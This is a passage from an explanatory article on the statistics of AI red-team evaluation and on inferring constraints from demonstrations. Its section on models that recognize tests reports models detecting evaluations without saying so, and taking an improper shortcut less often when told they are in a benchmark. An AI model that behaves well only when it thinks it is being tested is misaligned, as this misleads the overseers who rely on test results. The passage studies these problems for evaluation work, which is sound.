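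Even with perfect labels, a test set usually contains a much higher share of unacceptable cases than ordinary traffic, so a guardrail's flag is more likely to be correct on the test set. The table shows this for a classifier that catches 95% of unacceptable requests and wrongly flags 2% of acceptable ones. It compares the classifier's results on a test set where half the requests are unacceptable with those on the office agent's monthly requests, where 0.2% are.

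| | Test set | Office agent |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable requests | 50,000 | 200 |
| Correctly flagged (95%) | 47,500 | 190 |
| Acceptable requests | 50,000 | 99,800 |
| Wrongly flagged (2%) | 1,000 | 1,996 |
| Share of flags that are right | 97.9% | 8.7% |

The classifier is equally accurate on both kinds of request in both columns. But in the office, acceptable requests outnumber unacceptable ones by 499 to 1, so wrongly flagging 2% of the acceptable requests produces about ten times as many flags as the unacceptable ones do.

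A developer who knows both base rates can correct for the difference. The correction is simplest in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds. If s is the share of unacceptable cases in the test set and π is the base rate in use, then:

log-odds in use = log-odds on the test set + ln(π / (1 − π)) − ln(s / (1 − s))

The last term is zero when half the test set is unacceptable. With a base rate of 0.2%, the middle term is ln(0.002 / 0.998), or about −6.21. On the test set, the odds that a flag is right are 47.5 to 1, which gives log-odds of 3.86. Adding −6.21 gives −2.35, which means a flag has an 8.7% chance of being right at that base rate.

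The same shift applies to a classifier that gives each case a probability. If half of its training cases were unacceptable and it gives a request a 90% chance of being unacceptable, the corrected probability is 1.8%. The classifier has to give a request about 99.8% before the corrected probability reaches 50%.

The correction requires the true base rate, which is hard to estimate from one-sided feedback. If the rate were 0.1%, the shift would be −6.91 and only 4.5% of flags would be correct.

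A more serious limitation is that the correction changes only the proportions of acceptable and unacceptable cases. It assumes that each kind looks the same in testing as in use, which is often untrue of red-team cases. Testers write blatant or cunning requests, while an office agent's real mistakes tend to involve files that look routine. If the classifier catches 95% of the testers' unacceptable requests but only 40% of the real ones, it catches 80 a month instead of 190, and only 3.9% of its flags are right. But if the testers chose acceptable requests that resemble unacceptable ones, the classifier may wrongly flag far fewer than 2% of acceptable requests in ordinary traffic. At 0.2%, with 95% of unacceptable requests still caught, 49% of its flags would be right.

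The base rates are the same in both cases, so the −6.21 is too. The developer can't determine whether the answer is 3.9%, 8.7% or 49% from an adjustment based on proportions alone, so someone has to label real requests.

### How much a clean result proves

Developers often report that a model completed a red-team test without giving a harmful response. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (July 2026), Bandana Kaur of APIsec Research Labs works out how much evidence such a result provides. Kaur compares two hypotheses about a model: either its risk is elevated and it responds harmfully to a share p₁ of test prompts, or its risk is acceptable and that share is lower, p₀.

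If the prompts are independent, a model with harm rate p gets through one prompt safely with probability 1 − p and through n prompts with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The likelihood ratio compares how probable the clean result is under the two hypotheses:

Λ = [(1 − p₁) / (1 − p₀)]ⁿ

A ratio of 1 means the result gives no reason to prefer either hypothesis. The further the ratio falls below 1, the more strongly a clean result supports the hypothesis that the risk is acceptable.

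Kaur's main example uses 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, and harm rates of 0.001 and 0.0005. The riskier model would produce a clean result 59% of the time and the safer one 77% of the time, so the ratio of the first probability to the second is 0.77. After a clean result, a developer who started out thinking the two hypotheses equally likely would lower the probability of elevated risk only from 50% to about 44%.

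At the office agent's harm rate of 0.12%, a tester who checked 520 of its requests at random would have a 54% chance of finding no harm.

A clean result on the same 520 prompts is much stronger evidence when the harm is more common. If the harm rate is 1% for the riskier model and 0.5% for the safer one, a clean result cuts the odds of elevated risk by a factor of almost 14. Kaur uses this to argue against critics who dismiss safety benchmarks altogether. The table shows how many prompts a clean result needs to cut the odds by a given factor when the safer model's harm rate is half the riskier model's.

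| Harm rate of the riskier model | To cut the odds by 2 | By 10 | By 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 0.1% | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 0.01% | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
| 0.001% | 138,629 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

Which column to use depends on how bad a mistake would be. A regulator who starts from even odds, and who considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, needs a factor of 100. The largest of the eight public test suites that Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts, which is enough at a harm rate of 1% but far too few at 0.1%. For very rare harms, Kaur recommends that developers stop enlarging their benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence.

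A developer can always report an upper limit on the harm rate, which is more informative than saying that the test found no harmful outputs. For example, zero failures in 520 independent prompts gives 95% confidence that the harm rate on prompts of that kind is below 0.57%, or about one in 174.

Showing that one model is safer than another takes more data. If the true harm rates are 1% and 0.5%, a test with 520 prompts per model has a 22.6% chance of detecting the difference. For an 80% chance, each model would need about 3,679 prompts.

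### When one failure outweighs a clean result

Kaur also compares a clean result with a single failure. The probability of exactly one failure in n prompts is np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. If the safer model's rate is a fraction r of the riskier one's, the likelihood ratio for one failure is:

Λ₁ = (1/r) × [(1 − p₁) / (1 − p₀)]ⁿ⁻¹

In the main example this is 1.54, which raises the probability of elevated risk from 50% to about 61%. One failure therefore changes the developer's estimate more than a clean result does.

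When harm is rare, the evidence from a clean result, measured as the size of the logarithm of Λ, is close to np₁(1 − r). The evidence from one failure is close to ln(1/r) − np₁(1 − r). The two are equal when:

p₁ ≈ ln(1/r) / [2n(1 − r)]

For 520 prompts and r = 0.5, this crossing rate is 0.00133. One failure is stronger evidence than a clean result if the riskier model's harm rate is below that, and weaker evidence if it is above.

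At harm rates above about 0.0027, which is twice the crossing rate, a single failure in 520 prompts favors the safer hypothesis, because the riskier model would usually have failed more than once. At a harm rate of 1%, then, a clean result and a single failure both count in the model's favor, though the clean result counts for more.

Even so, if testers can reproduce a harmful response, the model is capable of producing it. No number of clean results can show that a model is incapable of a harmful response.

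### Discrimination matters more than success rate

Red teams often report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that produced a harmful response. Kaur shows that readers can't judge from this rate alone how much evidence a failed search provides. They also need to know how often the same search would succeed against a model whose risk is acceptable.

Call the chance of success against an unsafe model q₁ and the chance against an acceptable one q₀. When a search finds nothing, the likelihood ratio is (1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀). Kaur gives invented values to show the effect:

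| Search | q₁ | q₀ | Factor by which failed searches cut the odds of an unsafe model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminating, run once | 0.90 | 0.10 | 9 |
| Barely discriminating, run five times | 0.90 | 0.85 | 7.6 |
| Non-discriminating, run any number of times | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1 (no evidence) |

All three searches succeed against 90% of unsafe models. One run of the first provides as much evidence as about 4,400 fixed prompts would at harm rates of 0.001 and 0.0005. The last provides none, since it would fail as often against a safe model as against an unsafe one.

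A generous definition of success can raise q₀. One of Alvarado Garcia and colleagues' interviewees noted that some answers that look dangerous contain inaccurate or fictional instructions that nobody could use. A red team that counts these answers as successes will report breaking models that pose little real risk. Its success rate will rise, but it will be less able to tell safe models from unsafe ones.

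To estimate q₁, testers need a positive control, a model already known to have the flaw. Laboratories often build such models, but Kaur found that almost none report how often their search finds the flaw. Estimating q₀ is harder because it requires a model that everyone agrees is acceptable. If testers can only put an upper limit on q₀, they can still calculate the minimum strength of the evidence from a failed search.

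### What the calculation assumes

The formulas treat each trial as independent, but many prompts are near copies of one another, and a model that handles one safely will probably handle the others safely too. Two interviewees complained about near copies in AdvBench and in BeaverTails, another common dataset. Statisticians adjust for them by dividing the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts in each group of near copies and ρ is the correlation within a group. With groups of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, the 520 prompts count as about 153 independent ones, and the likelihood ratio rises from 0.77 to about 0.93. Kaur warns that using the reduced number in these formulas is only an approximation.

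It is easier to overstate the number of independent trials when a person does the testing. An expert who tries 100 prompts, adjusting each one based on the last response, has run one trial rather than 100. A second trial requires starting over with a different tester or random seed.

Developers also need to say what they counted. Anthropic's report on Claude 2, an early model, said that four of 328 test prompts drew a response more harmful than a standard refusal. But the company sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and didn't report how many of those were harmful. Users receive individual responses, so they would care about the harm rate per response. Kaur read nine such documents from AI companies and found only one harm rate with both an exact numerator and an exact denominator.

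The scoring rule also has to stay fixed between tests, or their results can't be compared. The harm rate depends on the model, the prompts and the judge, so a stricter judge that flags borderline answers will produce a higher rate for an unchanged model. Choosing a more sensitive judge before the test can be useful, because it counts more answers as harmful, and more common harms are easier to test for. Automated judges can also be inconsistent. One interviewee found that a popular one sometimes gave the same prompt different scores.

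Even when the trials are independent and the scoring is fixed, the result applies only to prompts like those in the test. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of people's conversations with chatbots. On a word-based measure, the benchmark prompts had an average similarity of 0.18 to one another but only 0.057 to the real queries. A neural measure gave nearly the same figures, 0.19 and 0.055.

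That gap is partly intentional, since red-team prompts should differ from ordinary questions. The real queries were mostly ordinary use, so the comparison doesn't show whether the benchmarks resemble real attacks. Kaur knows of no large public collection of attacks that could answer that question. But a developer who wants to draw conclusions about everyday use from a clean benchmark result has to argue that the two are related. Without that argument, the result sets no limit on the harm rate in deployment, because all the failures could be in the kinds of request the benchmark left out.

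### Models that recognize tests

If a model behaves differently when it detects a test, its test results are not a reliable guide to its behavior in use, and better prompts may not fix this. The results also stop being independent of one another. If the model recognizes a benchmark's style and becomes cautious, it will be cautious on all 520 prompts, so the 520 clean results all reflect the same response to being tested.

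Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, examined how readily and how well models distinguish evaluations from real deployment. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, an analysis by the policy think tank IAPS, AISI found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but disclosed this awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. Developers who search a model's output for remarks about being tested would therefore miss most cases.

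The figures for newer models are higher, though they measure something slightly different. AISI's December 2026 technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), concludes that many of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. 凤凰网's Chinese news report *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) gives one of its findings. In 96% of runs in a pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. The model may have considered this without concluding that it was being tested, and even that conclusion would not prove that it acted differently as a result.

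Suppose, as an invented worst case, that an unsafe model recognizes 80% of searches as tests and behaves perfectly in all of them. The discriminating search, which otherwise succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones, would succeed against this model only 18% of the time (0.2 × 0.9). If acceptable models behave the same whether or not they recognize a test, a failed search would cut the odds that the target is unsafe by a factor of 1.1 instead of 9. A positive control wouldn't reveal the problem unless it recognized tests as often as the real target did.

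There is little evidence about how much a model's behavior changes when it recognizes a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a forum post that stresses how tentative its results are, describes an experiment that gave Anthropic's models a task with an improper shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when a line at the start of the prompt said that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The same line lowered the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. This was a single task, but it suggests that a test that looks like one could make Fable 5.2's rate of misconduct appear several times lower than it is.

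Anthropic examined the internals of Mythos 5.2 for signs that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice, and its reviewers found strong signs in 43% of the transcripts they audited. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that this figure doesn't show whether the model behaved better or worse in those cases, or by how much. The direct way to find out is to run the same task with and without signs of a test, as peralice did, and publish both rates. AISI cites growing test awareness as one reason to interpret its own sabotage findings cautiously.

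### Designing a test whose results carry over

Developers can avoid several of these problems by drawing some of their test cases from real traffic. Random samples give an estimate of how often harm occurs, but they contain few harmful cases. Targeted samples find harmful cases quickly but give no overall rate. Combining the two methods can provide both an estimated rate and enough harmful cases to study, if the developer records each case's chance of selection.

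In an invented example, the office agent shares 99,000 files in a month, 120 of which should have stayed private. The developer ranks the files by a rough risk score and puts the top 2,000 in one group. Reviewers read half of that group and about 4% of the rest. We assume that they make no mistakes and that each sample contains the expected number of wrongly shared files.

| Group | Files shared | Files reviewed | Chance of selection | Harms found | Estimated harms in group |
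|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High risk score | 2,000 | 1,000 | 0.50 | 36 | 72 |
| All other files | 97,000 | 4,000 | 0.041 | 2 | 48.5 |

To estimate the total, the developer divides the number of harms found in each group by the chance that a file in that group was selected, which gives 120.5, almost exactly the true total. Dividing the 38 harms by the 5,000 files reviewed would give a rate of 0.76%, more than six times the true rate. At two minutes a file, the review takes about 167 hours, half the time a purely random search would need to find 12 harms.

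The estimate is rough because much of it depends on two cases. Allowing only for chance in the larger group, the total could plausibly lie between about 80 and 250. Reviewing more of the ordinary-looking files would narrow the range. Reviewing none of them would save 133 hours but leave the developer with no way to estimate the harms in them, however carefully the reviewers had read the high-risk files.

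This method works only for cases drawn from a known pool. A prompt that a tester invents has no selection probability to record, so the developer should report results on invented prompts separately and use them to show which failures are possible. The random sample of real requests can then show how common those failures are among the actions the system already takes. Real requests are also less likely than invented prompts to look like a test.

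Testers should also record failed attempts. If two of 40 separate searches succeed and the dataset includes only those two, readers can't calculate the success rate, and a later team can't check whether the other 38 would work on a new model. Many of the failed prompts are also requests that the model handled correctly, some close to the harm boundary, and a developer training a guardrail needs these as much as the prompts that succeeded. Testers should note the model version, the judge, the number of responses sampled and whether they were building on an earlier attempt in each entry when they run the test, because these details are difficult to reconstruct afterwards.

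## Inferring constraints from behavior that respected them

Constraint inference works out unknown constraints from the behavior of agents that obey them. If someone passes up an available gain, something probably forbade it. For example, a truck driver who takes the longer of two roads every day may know that the shorter one is closed to trucks. Most organizations have far more records of people doing a job properly than incident reports and red-team results, which record what systems did wrong. The method appeals to safety researchers because nobody has to cause harm to produce the data.

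The inference works only if the observer knows what the driver wanted. If the longer road is also more scenic, the driver may have chosen it for the view and not because of a rule. Researchers therefore usually start with a known reward, predict what an agent would do if nothing were forbidden, and look for the constraint that best explains why the observed behavior differs from the prediction.

### Scoring a candidate constraint

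Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this idea into an algorithm. They assume that agents usually choose well but sometimes don't. A trajectory ξ is a complete sequence of states and actions, and its probability rises exponentially with its total reward R(ξ):

P(ξ) = exp(R(ξ)) / Z

Dividing by Z, the sum of exp(R) over all permitted trajectories, makes the probabilities add up to 1. A new constraint removes some trajectories from that sum, so Z shrinks and each remaining trajectory becomes more probable. The constraint that best explains the demonstrations is the one that removes the most probability without excluding any demonstration.

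If any combination of bans were allowed, the winner would always be a ban on everything that nobody demonstrated. Scobee and Sastry avoid this by considering simple constraints one at a time. Each forbids a single state, a single action, or a single feature that several states may share. The algorithm repeats four steps:

1. Calculate how often an agent that obeys the constraints found so far would run into each remaining candidate.
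2. Discard every candidate that any demonstration violates.
3. Pick the candidate that removes the most probability.
4. Add it if it improves the fit by more than a set threshold, and otherwise stop.

The algorithm measures fit by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the observed trajectories and the predicted ones, which is zero when they match exactly. It chooses one constraint at a time, a greedy approach that can miss the best combination. Two greedy choices still remove at least 75% of the probability that the best pair would remove, and the guarantee never falls below about 63%, however many constraints the algorithm adds.

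### Three routes

Suppose an agent can take route A (worth 2), B (worth 1) or C (worth −3). An observer watches ten trips, and the agent takes B every time.

| Route | Reward | exp(reward) | Probability with no constraint | Probability if A is forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 7.389 | 72.7% | 0% |
| B | 1 | 2.718 | 26.8% | 98.2% |
| C | −3 | 0.050 | 0.5% | 1.8% |
| Z | | | 10.157 | 2.768 |

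With no constraint, the chance of ten trips along B is 0.268¹⁰, or about two in a million. If a rule forbids A, the chance is 83%. Forbidding A multiplies the likelihood of the demonstrations by about 440,000. Forbidding C alone multiplies it by only 1.05, because the agent would almost never have taken C anyway.

A constraint that removes a share p of the probability multiplies the likelihood of N demonstrations by 1 / (1 − p)ᴺ and lowers the KL divergence by −ln(1 − p). Forbidding A lowers the divergence by 1.30, and then forbidding C lowers it by another 0.018. Scobee and Sastry's preferred threshold is 0.1, so the algorithm would forbid A and stop. At that threshold, the algorithm ignores any constraint that removes less than about 9.5% of the remaining probability.

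A ban on C may well exist, but these ten trips would look the same without it. The fact that nobody took an action is much evidence of a ban only if the action would otherwise have been tempting.

More data can help a little. Over 1,000 trips with A forbidden, the formula predicts about 18 along C, so seeing none would be strong evidence that C is banned too. The algorithm would still reject the ban, because the KL divergence depends on the proportions of trips, not their number. A developer with a large dataset could lower the threshold. But the prediction of 18 trips assumes that agents often choose badly. If the agent followed its reward three times as closely, it would take C about six times in a million trips, so even a very large dataset would reveal little about whether C is banned.

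### Results on grids and a real floor

Scobee and Sastry tested the algorithm on a 9-by-9 grid. Agents had to travel from the bottom-left corner to the bottom-right, moving in any of eight directions, and lost reward for the distance they covered. From 100 demonstrations, the algorithm correctly inferred a forbidden feature, a forbidden action and forbidden states. It missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. That move leads away from the goal, so agents would rarely have made it even if it were allowed.

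The researchers then varied the threshold and the number of demonstrations and measured the false positive rate, which here means the share of inferred constraints that did not exist. The rate fell as demonstrations increased and rose as the threshold dropped. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, the inferred constraints fit the data closely, but many were false.

When there are few demonstrations, the algorithm may infer that a harmless option is forbidden because no demonstration includes it. If agents take the option on 30% of trips, the chance that it never appears is 34% with three demonstrations and 3% with ten.

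In a second experiment, 16 volunteers walked across a room around an obstacle. The researchers first learned a reward from people crossing the empty floor, then divided the floor into one-foot squares and looked for forbidden ones. The algorithm found the obstacle in the middle, but it missed some of the squares the obstacle covered and marked three that were free. A lower threshold would have marked more of the obstacle's squares but could also have marked more free ones.

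Actions in these experiments always had the predicted effect. McPherson, Stocking and Sastry (2021), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations*, extended the method to agents whose actions sometimes have unintended effects. Such an agent can't be certain of avoiding a forbidden state, so the constraint limits the probability of entering one. The algorithm sets each limit as low as it can without excluding a risk that a demonstrator took, so it also estimates how much risk demonstrators tolerate.

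In one test, the agent slipped in a random direction on 10% of its moves. The first five constraints the algorithm inferred from 100 demonstrations were correct. The remaining true constraints lay outside the area the demonstrators had visited, and the algorithm placed the sixth constraint at the edge of that area, where none existed. An observer can easily mistake actions that demonstrators never took for actions they were not allowed to take.

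### Constraints that bind

Optimization theory has an exact counterpart to the lesson of route C. Write a constraint as c(x) ≤ 0, so that c is negative when the agent is inside the limit and zero when it is right at the limit. Its multiplier λ measures how much reward the agent would gain if someone loosened the limit slightly. Under mild conditions, the best permitted choice satisfies:

λ ≥ 0, c(x) ≤ 0, λ × c(x) = 0

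The last equation is called complementary slackness. It requires at least one of the two factors to be zero, so the multiplier is zero unless the constraint binds.

A driver whose reward at v kilometers per hour is −(v − 130)²/100 prefers to drive at 130. On a road with a limit of 100, the driver goes at exactly 100, and the multiplier λ is 0.6 because an extra kilometer per hour would add about 0.6 to the reward. An observer who knows the reward can infer the limit from the driver's speed. Another driver prefers 90 and drives at 90, so the multiplier is zero and the observer can't tell from that speed whether the limit is 100 or 150, or whether there is a limit at all.

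Only active constraints, those that change what the agent does, leave evidence. But they also make the agent's reward harder to learn. In *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023) studied the reverse problem, in which the observer knows the constraints and tries to infer the reward. They asked whether even unlimited data could identify the true reward, and proved that active constraints generally widen the set of rewards that fit the behavior.

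In one example, an agent chooses somewhat randomly between two actions, worth 0 and 2. It would choose the better action 88% of the time, but a constraint holds it to 75%. An observer who doesn't know about the constraint would conclude that the better action is worth 1.10 more than the other. An observer who does know can conclude only that the difference is at least 1.10, because a difference of 2 or 20 would produce the same behavior.

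The example also shows that behavior alone can't establish whether a constraint exists. An agent with a cap and a reward difference of 2 acts just like an agent with no cap and a difference of 1.10. If the agents moved to a job without the cap, the first would choose the better action 88% of the time and the second would stay at 75%.

The same problem arises with the three routes. Suppose no rule forbids A but the agent dislikes it as much as C, so that both are worth −3. The chance of ten trips along B is then 70%, compared with 83% if A is worth 2 and forbidden, so ten such trips are only slight evidence that A is forbidden rather than disliked. Liu and colleagues note that many combinations of reward and constraint can explain the same demonstrations, which is why most methods in the field assume the observer knows the reward.

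### Neural networks and the need to explore

Checking candidate constraints one by one is practical on a grid but not for a robot whose state consists of dozens of continuous measurements. In *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2021) replaced the list with a neural network. The network gives each state-action pair a score between 0 and 1, where near 1 means permitted. A trajectory's score is the product of the scores of its steps.

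Their introductory example has two bridges and a lion. The expert takes the longer route over the upper bridge because the lion is on the lower one, but the simulator in which the agent trains has no lion. Training alternates between two stages. In the first, the agent learns to collect as much reward as it can under the current constraint. The second raises the network's scores for the steps the expert took and lowers them for the steps the agent took. In the first round the agent heads for the lower bridge, the scores there fall, and in later rounds the agent learns to avoid it. Another term in the training objective keeps most scores close to 1, so that the network forbids as little as possible.

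One test involved a track with golden tiles, each worth a reward of 3. An agent without constraints stepped back and forth on one tile instead of driving around the track. An agent with the learned constraint drove around as intended. The method and a competing imitation method both reached expert-level performance with two simulated robots that had to stay on one side of an invisible boundary.

The two methods' results differed when the researchers applied constraints learned from a four-legged robot to other robots, one of them with two disabled legs. Only the new method's constraints let these robots perform at an expert level. The competing method's constraints prevented every violation but blocked so much that the robots did worse than robots trained with no constraint.

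Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, point out that when the scores are multiplied, one unfamiliar step can give an entire trajectory a low score. Even if every step scores 0.99, a trajectory of 100 steps scores only 0.37. An uncertain step with a large reward can still attract the agent. They instead judge each step separately and try to keep the value of unfamiliar states below that of the nearest demonstrated ones. This gives the agent a reason to return to familiar states after straying, but the method still treats unfamiliar states as probably unsafe.

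A more serious difficulty for real systems is that the agent has to try the lower bridge before the network can learn to forbid it. This is harmless in a simulator without a lion. On a live system, each round of training could cause real violations, although methods that explore outward from states known to be safe can reduce the number. Some methods avoid exploration by using a fixed dataset. The main earlier one, ICSDICE, needs recordings of both experts and agents that may have broken the constraint, and for an office agent, some of the latter would show leaks.

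### Imagining the violations instead

*Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) presents CF-KKT, a method that learns a constraint from expert demonstrations alone. The name stands for "counterfactual" and the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, which are optimality conditions that include complementary slackness.

The method first trains a model to predict what happens after each action, using only the experts' recordings. It then takes 24-step stretches from the demonstrations and makes 64 random variations of each. The model predicts where each variation would lead and how much reward it would earn, including an estimate of the reward after the last step. If a variation earns more than the expert's actions, the method treats it as breaking the constraint.

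The researchers prove that this assumption holds under ideal conditions. Suppose the expert is optimal, the model's predictions are exact, and a variation earns more reward than the expert did without breaking any constraint. The expert could then have earned a higher total by following that variation and continuing in the best permitted way, which contradicts the premise that the expert was optimal. Any variation that earns more reward must therefore break a constraint somewhere. In the example with three routes, the method would generate A, find that it earns more reward than B, and mark it as forbidden. It would discard C, so it has the same blind spot as the earlier methods.

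A neural network learns a constraint that assigns high cost to the imagined violations and acceptable cost to the expert's steps, while roughly satisfying the optimality conditions.

Zhang and colleagues first tested the method in four mazes with hidden obstacles. They scored each learned map by its overlap with the true forbidden area, where 1 is a perfect match. CF-KKT averaged 0.707 and ICSDICE 0.425, although ICSDICE also had 7,000 steps of data that could include violations. In the maze with a zigzag obstacle, a planner that used CF-KKT's map spent 9.3% of its time in the forbidden area, compared with 20.9% for ICSDICE. Even a planner with the true map spent 6.0% of its time there, because it cut across the obstacle's corners.

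The next experiments used five tasks with simulated robots. The table shows the average number of steps, out of 1,000, on which each robot broke the constraint. The last column gives the share of imagined violations that actually broke the constraint at some point.

| Task | What the constraint forbids | ICSDICE | CF-KKT | Imagined violations that were real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, speed limit | Forward speed above 0.5 | 87.5 | 2.8 | 100% |
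| Ant, joint limit | Combined speed of four joints above 1 | 82.3 | 15.3 | 100% |
| Hopper | Foot angle beyond 0.3 | 110.6 | 17.6 | 92% |
| Walker | Forward speed above 1 | 170.1 | 74.3 | 100% |
| HalfCheetah | Position behind −3 | 83.0 | 54.3 | 95% |

CF-KKT reduced violations relative to ICSDICE on every task, by 35% to 97%. The smallest improvement, on HalfCheetah, could be due to chance, since both methods' results varied widely over the ten runs. Fewer violations sometimes came with less reward. The ant with a speed limit earned about 10% less under CF-KKT than under ICSDICE, while the ant with a joint limit earned 8% more.

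Looking several steps ahead was important for HalfCheetah, because a change in the robot's actions takes time to affect its position. None of the imagined violations broke the constraint on the first step, so a method that examined only the next action would have missed them all. By the last step, 83% of them were in the forbidden region.

Zhang and colleagues also tried each source of evidence separately. A network that learned only from imagined violations rejected every step in the test data, acceptable or not. Two robots trained under such networks never broke the constraint but earned almost no reward. A network that learned only from the experts was too permissive on four of the five tasks. Combining the two sources brought the share of steps the network allowed much closer to the correct share.

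Only the constraint was learned entirely from safe data. The researchers trained the robots they tested using a further 200,000 recorded steps that could include violations, which they first filtered with the learned constraint. The method also depends on a good model of what happens away from the demonstrations, where the model has the least data.

### From robots to language

Language agents are a harder case because their actions are words and tool calls, which can be combined in a practically endless number of sequences. In *Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents*, Chua, Wang and Yao (2025) propose a framework in which an agent would learn its constraints from examples of text. Their experiment is much smaller than the proposal. An agent moves around a 5-by-5 grid by reading sentences such as "You are in room (1, 2)" and choosing a direction.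 It earns a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and has to avoid a danger zone. The researchers later add a second danger zone.

This is only a partial test of constraint inference, because the training data includes labeled examples of agents entering the danger zone. The researchers also set the reward in advance. In the basic version, the learned constraint is a table giving the probability of violation for each move in each room, so there is no written rule that a person could read and correct.

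They repeated the experiment with DistilBERT, a small language model. The table shows the results before the second danger zone appeared.

| Version with DistilBERT | Episodes that reached the goal safely | Violations per episode |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 30% | 1.34 |
| Learned constraint | 20% | 0 |
| Hand-coded constraint | 90% | 0.08 |

The learned constraint eliminated violations, but the agent rarely reached the goal. The spread in the results suggests that it succeeded consistently in two of the ten trials and failed in the other eight. The hand-coded constraint shows that a safe route existed and that the model could learn it. As with the robots that earned almost nothing, a count of zero violations is uninformative without a measure of how much work the agent got done.

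*Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (Lin and Brown, 2026) uses data closer to what companies use to train language models. People compare two trajectories and choose the one they prefer. Each person has different goals, but Lin and Brown assume that everyone shares the same idea of what is unsafe. A person's reward for a step is therefore a personal part plus a shared part, which is −K if the step is unsafe and 0 otherwise.

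If the penalty K is large enough, a single reward model trained on unlimited comparisons will rank every safe trajectory above every unsafe one, even if the observer doesn't know anyone's goals. For a trajectory of L steps, K has to exceed 2L times the largest personal reward for a step. With ten steps and personal rewards between −1 and 1, two trajectories can differ by at most 20 in personal reward, so a penalty above 20 always outweighs the difference.

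But the same reward model also reflects people's goals, and a large group can dominate it. Suppose there are 100 possible trajectories, and whenever people disagree about which of two is better, the largest group ranks at least 50 other trajectories between them. If that group supplies more than 66% of the comparisons, the model's ranking will match the group's exactly.

Lin and Brown saw a milder form of this in a simulated running task. Most users preferred standing still to running and supplied ten times as much data as the others. The reward model correctly favored safe trajectories, but it also gave too much reward for standing still. An agent that used it for a new task would learn the majority's goal along with the shared safety rule.

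Their solution is to learn a set of short behaviors, or skills, from the comparisons and let the agent combine these skills to perform the new task. Since people preferred each skill partly for its safety, combinations should usually be safe too. They report that this greatly reduced violations in simulated environments and worked in a preliminary task modeled on language-model use.

The assumption of shared safety standards is plausible for collisions but less so for office work, where Guo and colleagues found that people often disagree about which disclosures are acceptable. Many mistakes are also too minor to justify a penalty that outweighs everything else. The employee with the unfinished poster would have preferred the agent not to share it, but a colleague in a hurry might have considered the link worth the embarrassment.

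### Replacing the known reward and the expert

Robotics researchers assume a known reward and a demonstrator who is close to optimal. A developer inferring an office agent's constraints from employees' records would need substitutes for both.

The simplest substitute for the reward is a count of completed requests. But employees also care about being polite, saving time and not bothering people, and a reward that leaves these out will make ordinary preferences look like prohibitions. A reward model trained on people's ratings would cover more of what people care about, but it would hide real prohibitions. Raters mark down responses that leak information, so leaking a file no longer looks like a gain under their reward, and an employee's decision not to leak it is not evidence of a rule. Lin and Brown describe one remedy, Safe RLHF, which learns a reward and a constraint separately but needs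 a different kind of label for each.

Errors in the reward can lead to many more constraint violations, even in simple tasks. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the true reward with one that a neural network had learned, violations by the ant with a joint limit rose from 15.3 to 89.4 per 1,000 steps. They reduced the rate to 67.0 by training the network to match how the true reward changes with each state and action, but that requires access to the true reward.

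Inferring a ban from what employees didn't do is also difficult because they pass up options for many reasons. Suppose that on 200 occasions an employee could have answered a question faster by sending the whole personnel file, and nobody ever did. If employees knew about the file every time and, without a rule against it, would have sent it 30% of the time, this record multiplies the odds of a ban by about 10³¹. If they knew about the file on only five of those occasions, the factor is about 6, even though the logs would be identical.

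Real employees also break rules. Scobee and Sastry's algorithm discards any constraint that even one demonstration violates, so one careless email would prevent it from inferring a ban on sharing salaries. They suggest that future versions tolerate occasional violations. Such a version would have to distinguish a rule that people sometimes break from a habit they usually follow.

What the algorithm can infer also depends on the list of candidate constraints. Employees share some posters and hold back others, so a ban on sharing posters would contradict the demonstrations. The algorithm could infer the correct rule only if the data recorded whether each poster was ready to show, and in the example from the first section, only the poster's owner knew that.

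Missing a constraint that employees never had reason to break can be harmful, because an AI agent with different abilities may have reason to break it. For example, no employee would read 10,000 personnel files to answer a question about vacation policy, so records of employees' behavior contain no sign of a rule against it. But an agent that can read all the files in a minute may find this the quickest way to get the answer.

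For now, these methods are better suited to suggesting rules than to enforcing them. A developer could look for options that appear useful but employees consistently avoid, then ask the employees why. Their answers would show which options were prohibited, which were avoided out of habit, and which nobody had noticed. The developer should also ask about actions that only the agent could take, because employees' past behavior provides almost no evidence about them.

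## Learning from human stops and interventions

A person watching an agent work can object to actions that no employee would have tried. Supervisors do this when they interrupt a coding agent, take the wheel of a self-driving car or press a robot's emergency stop. A stop is evidence that something in the agent's course of action was going wrong.

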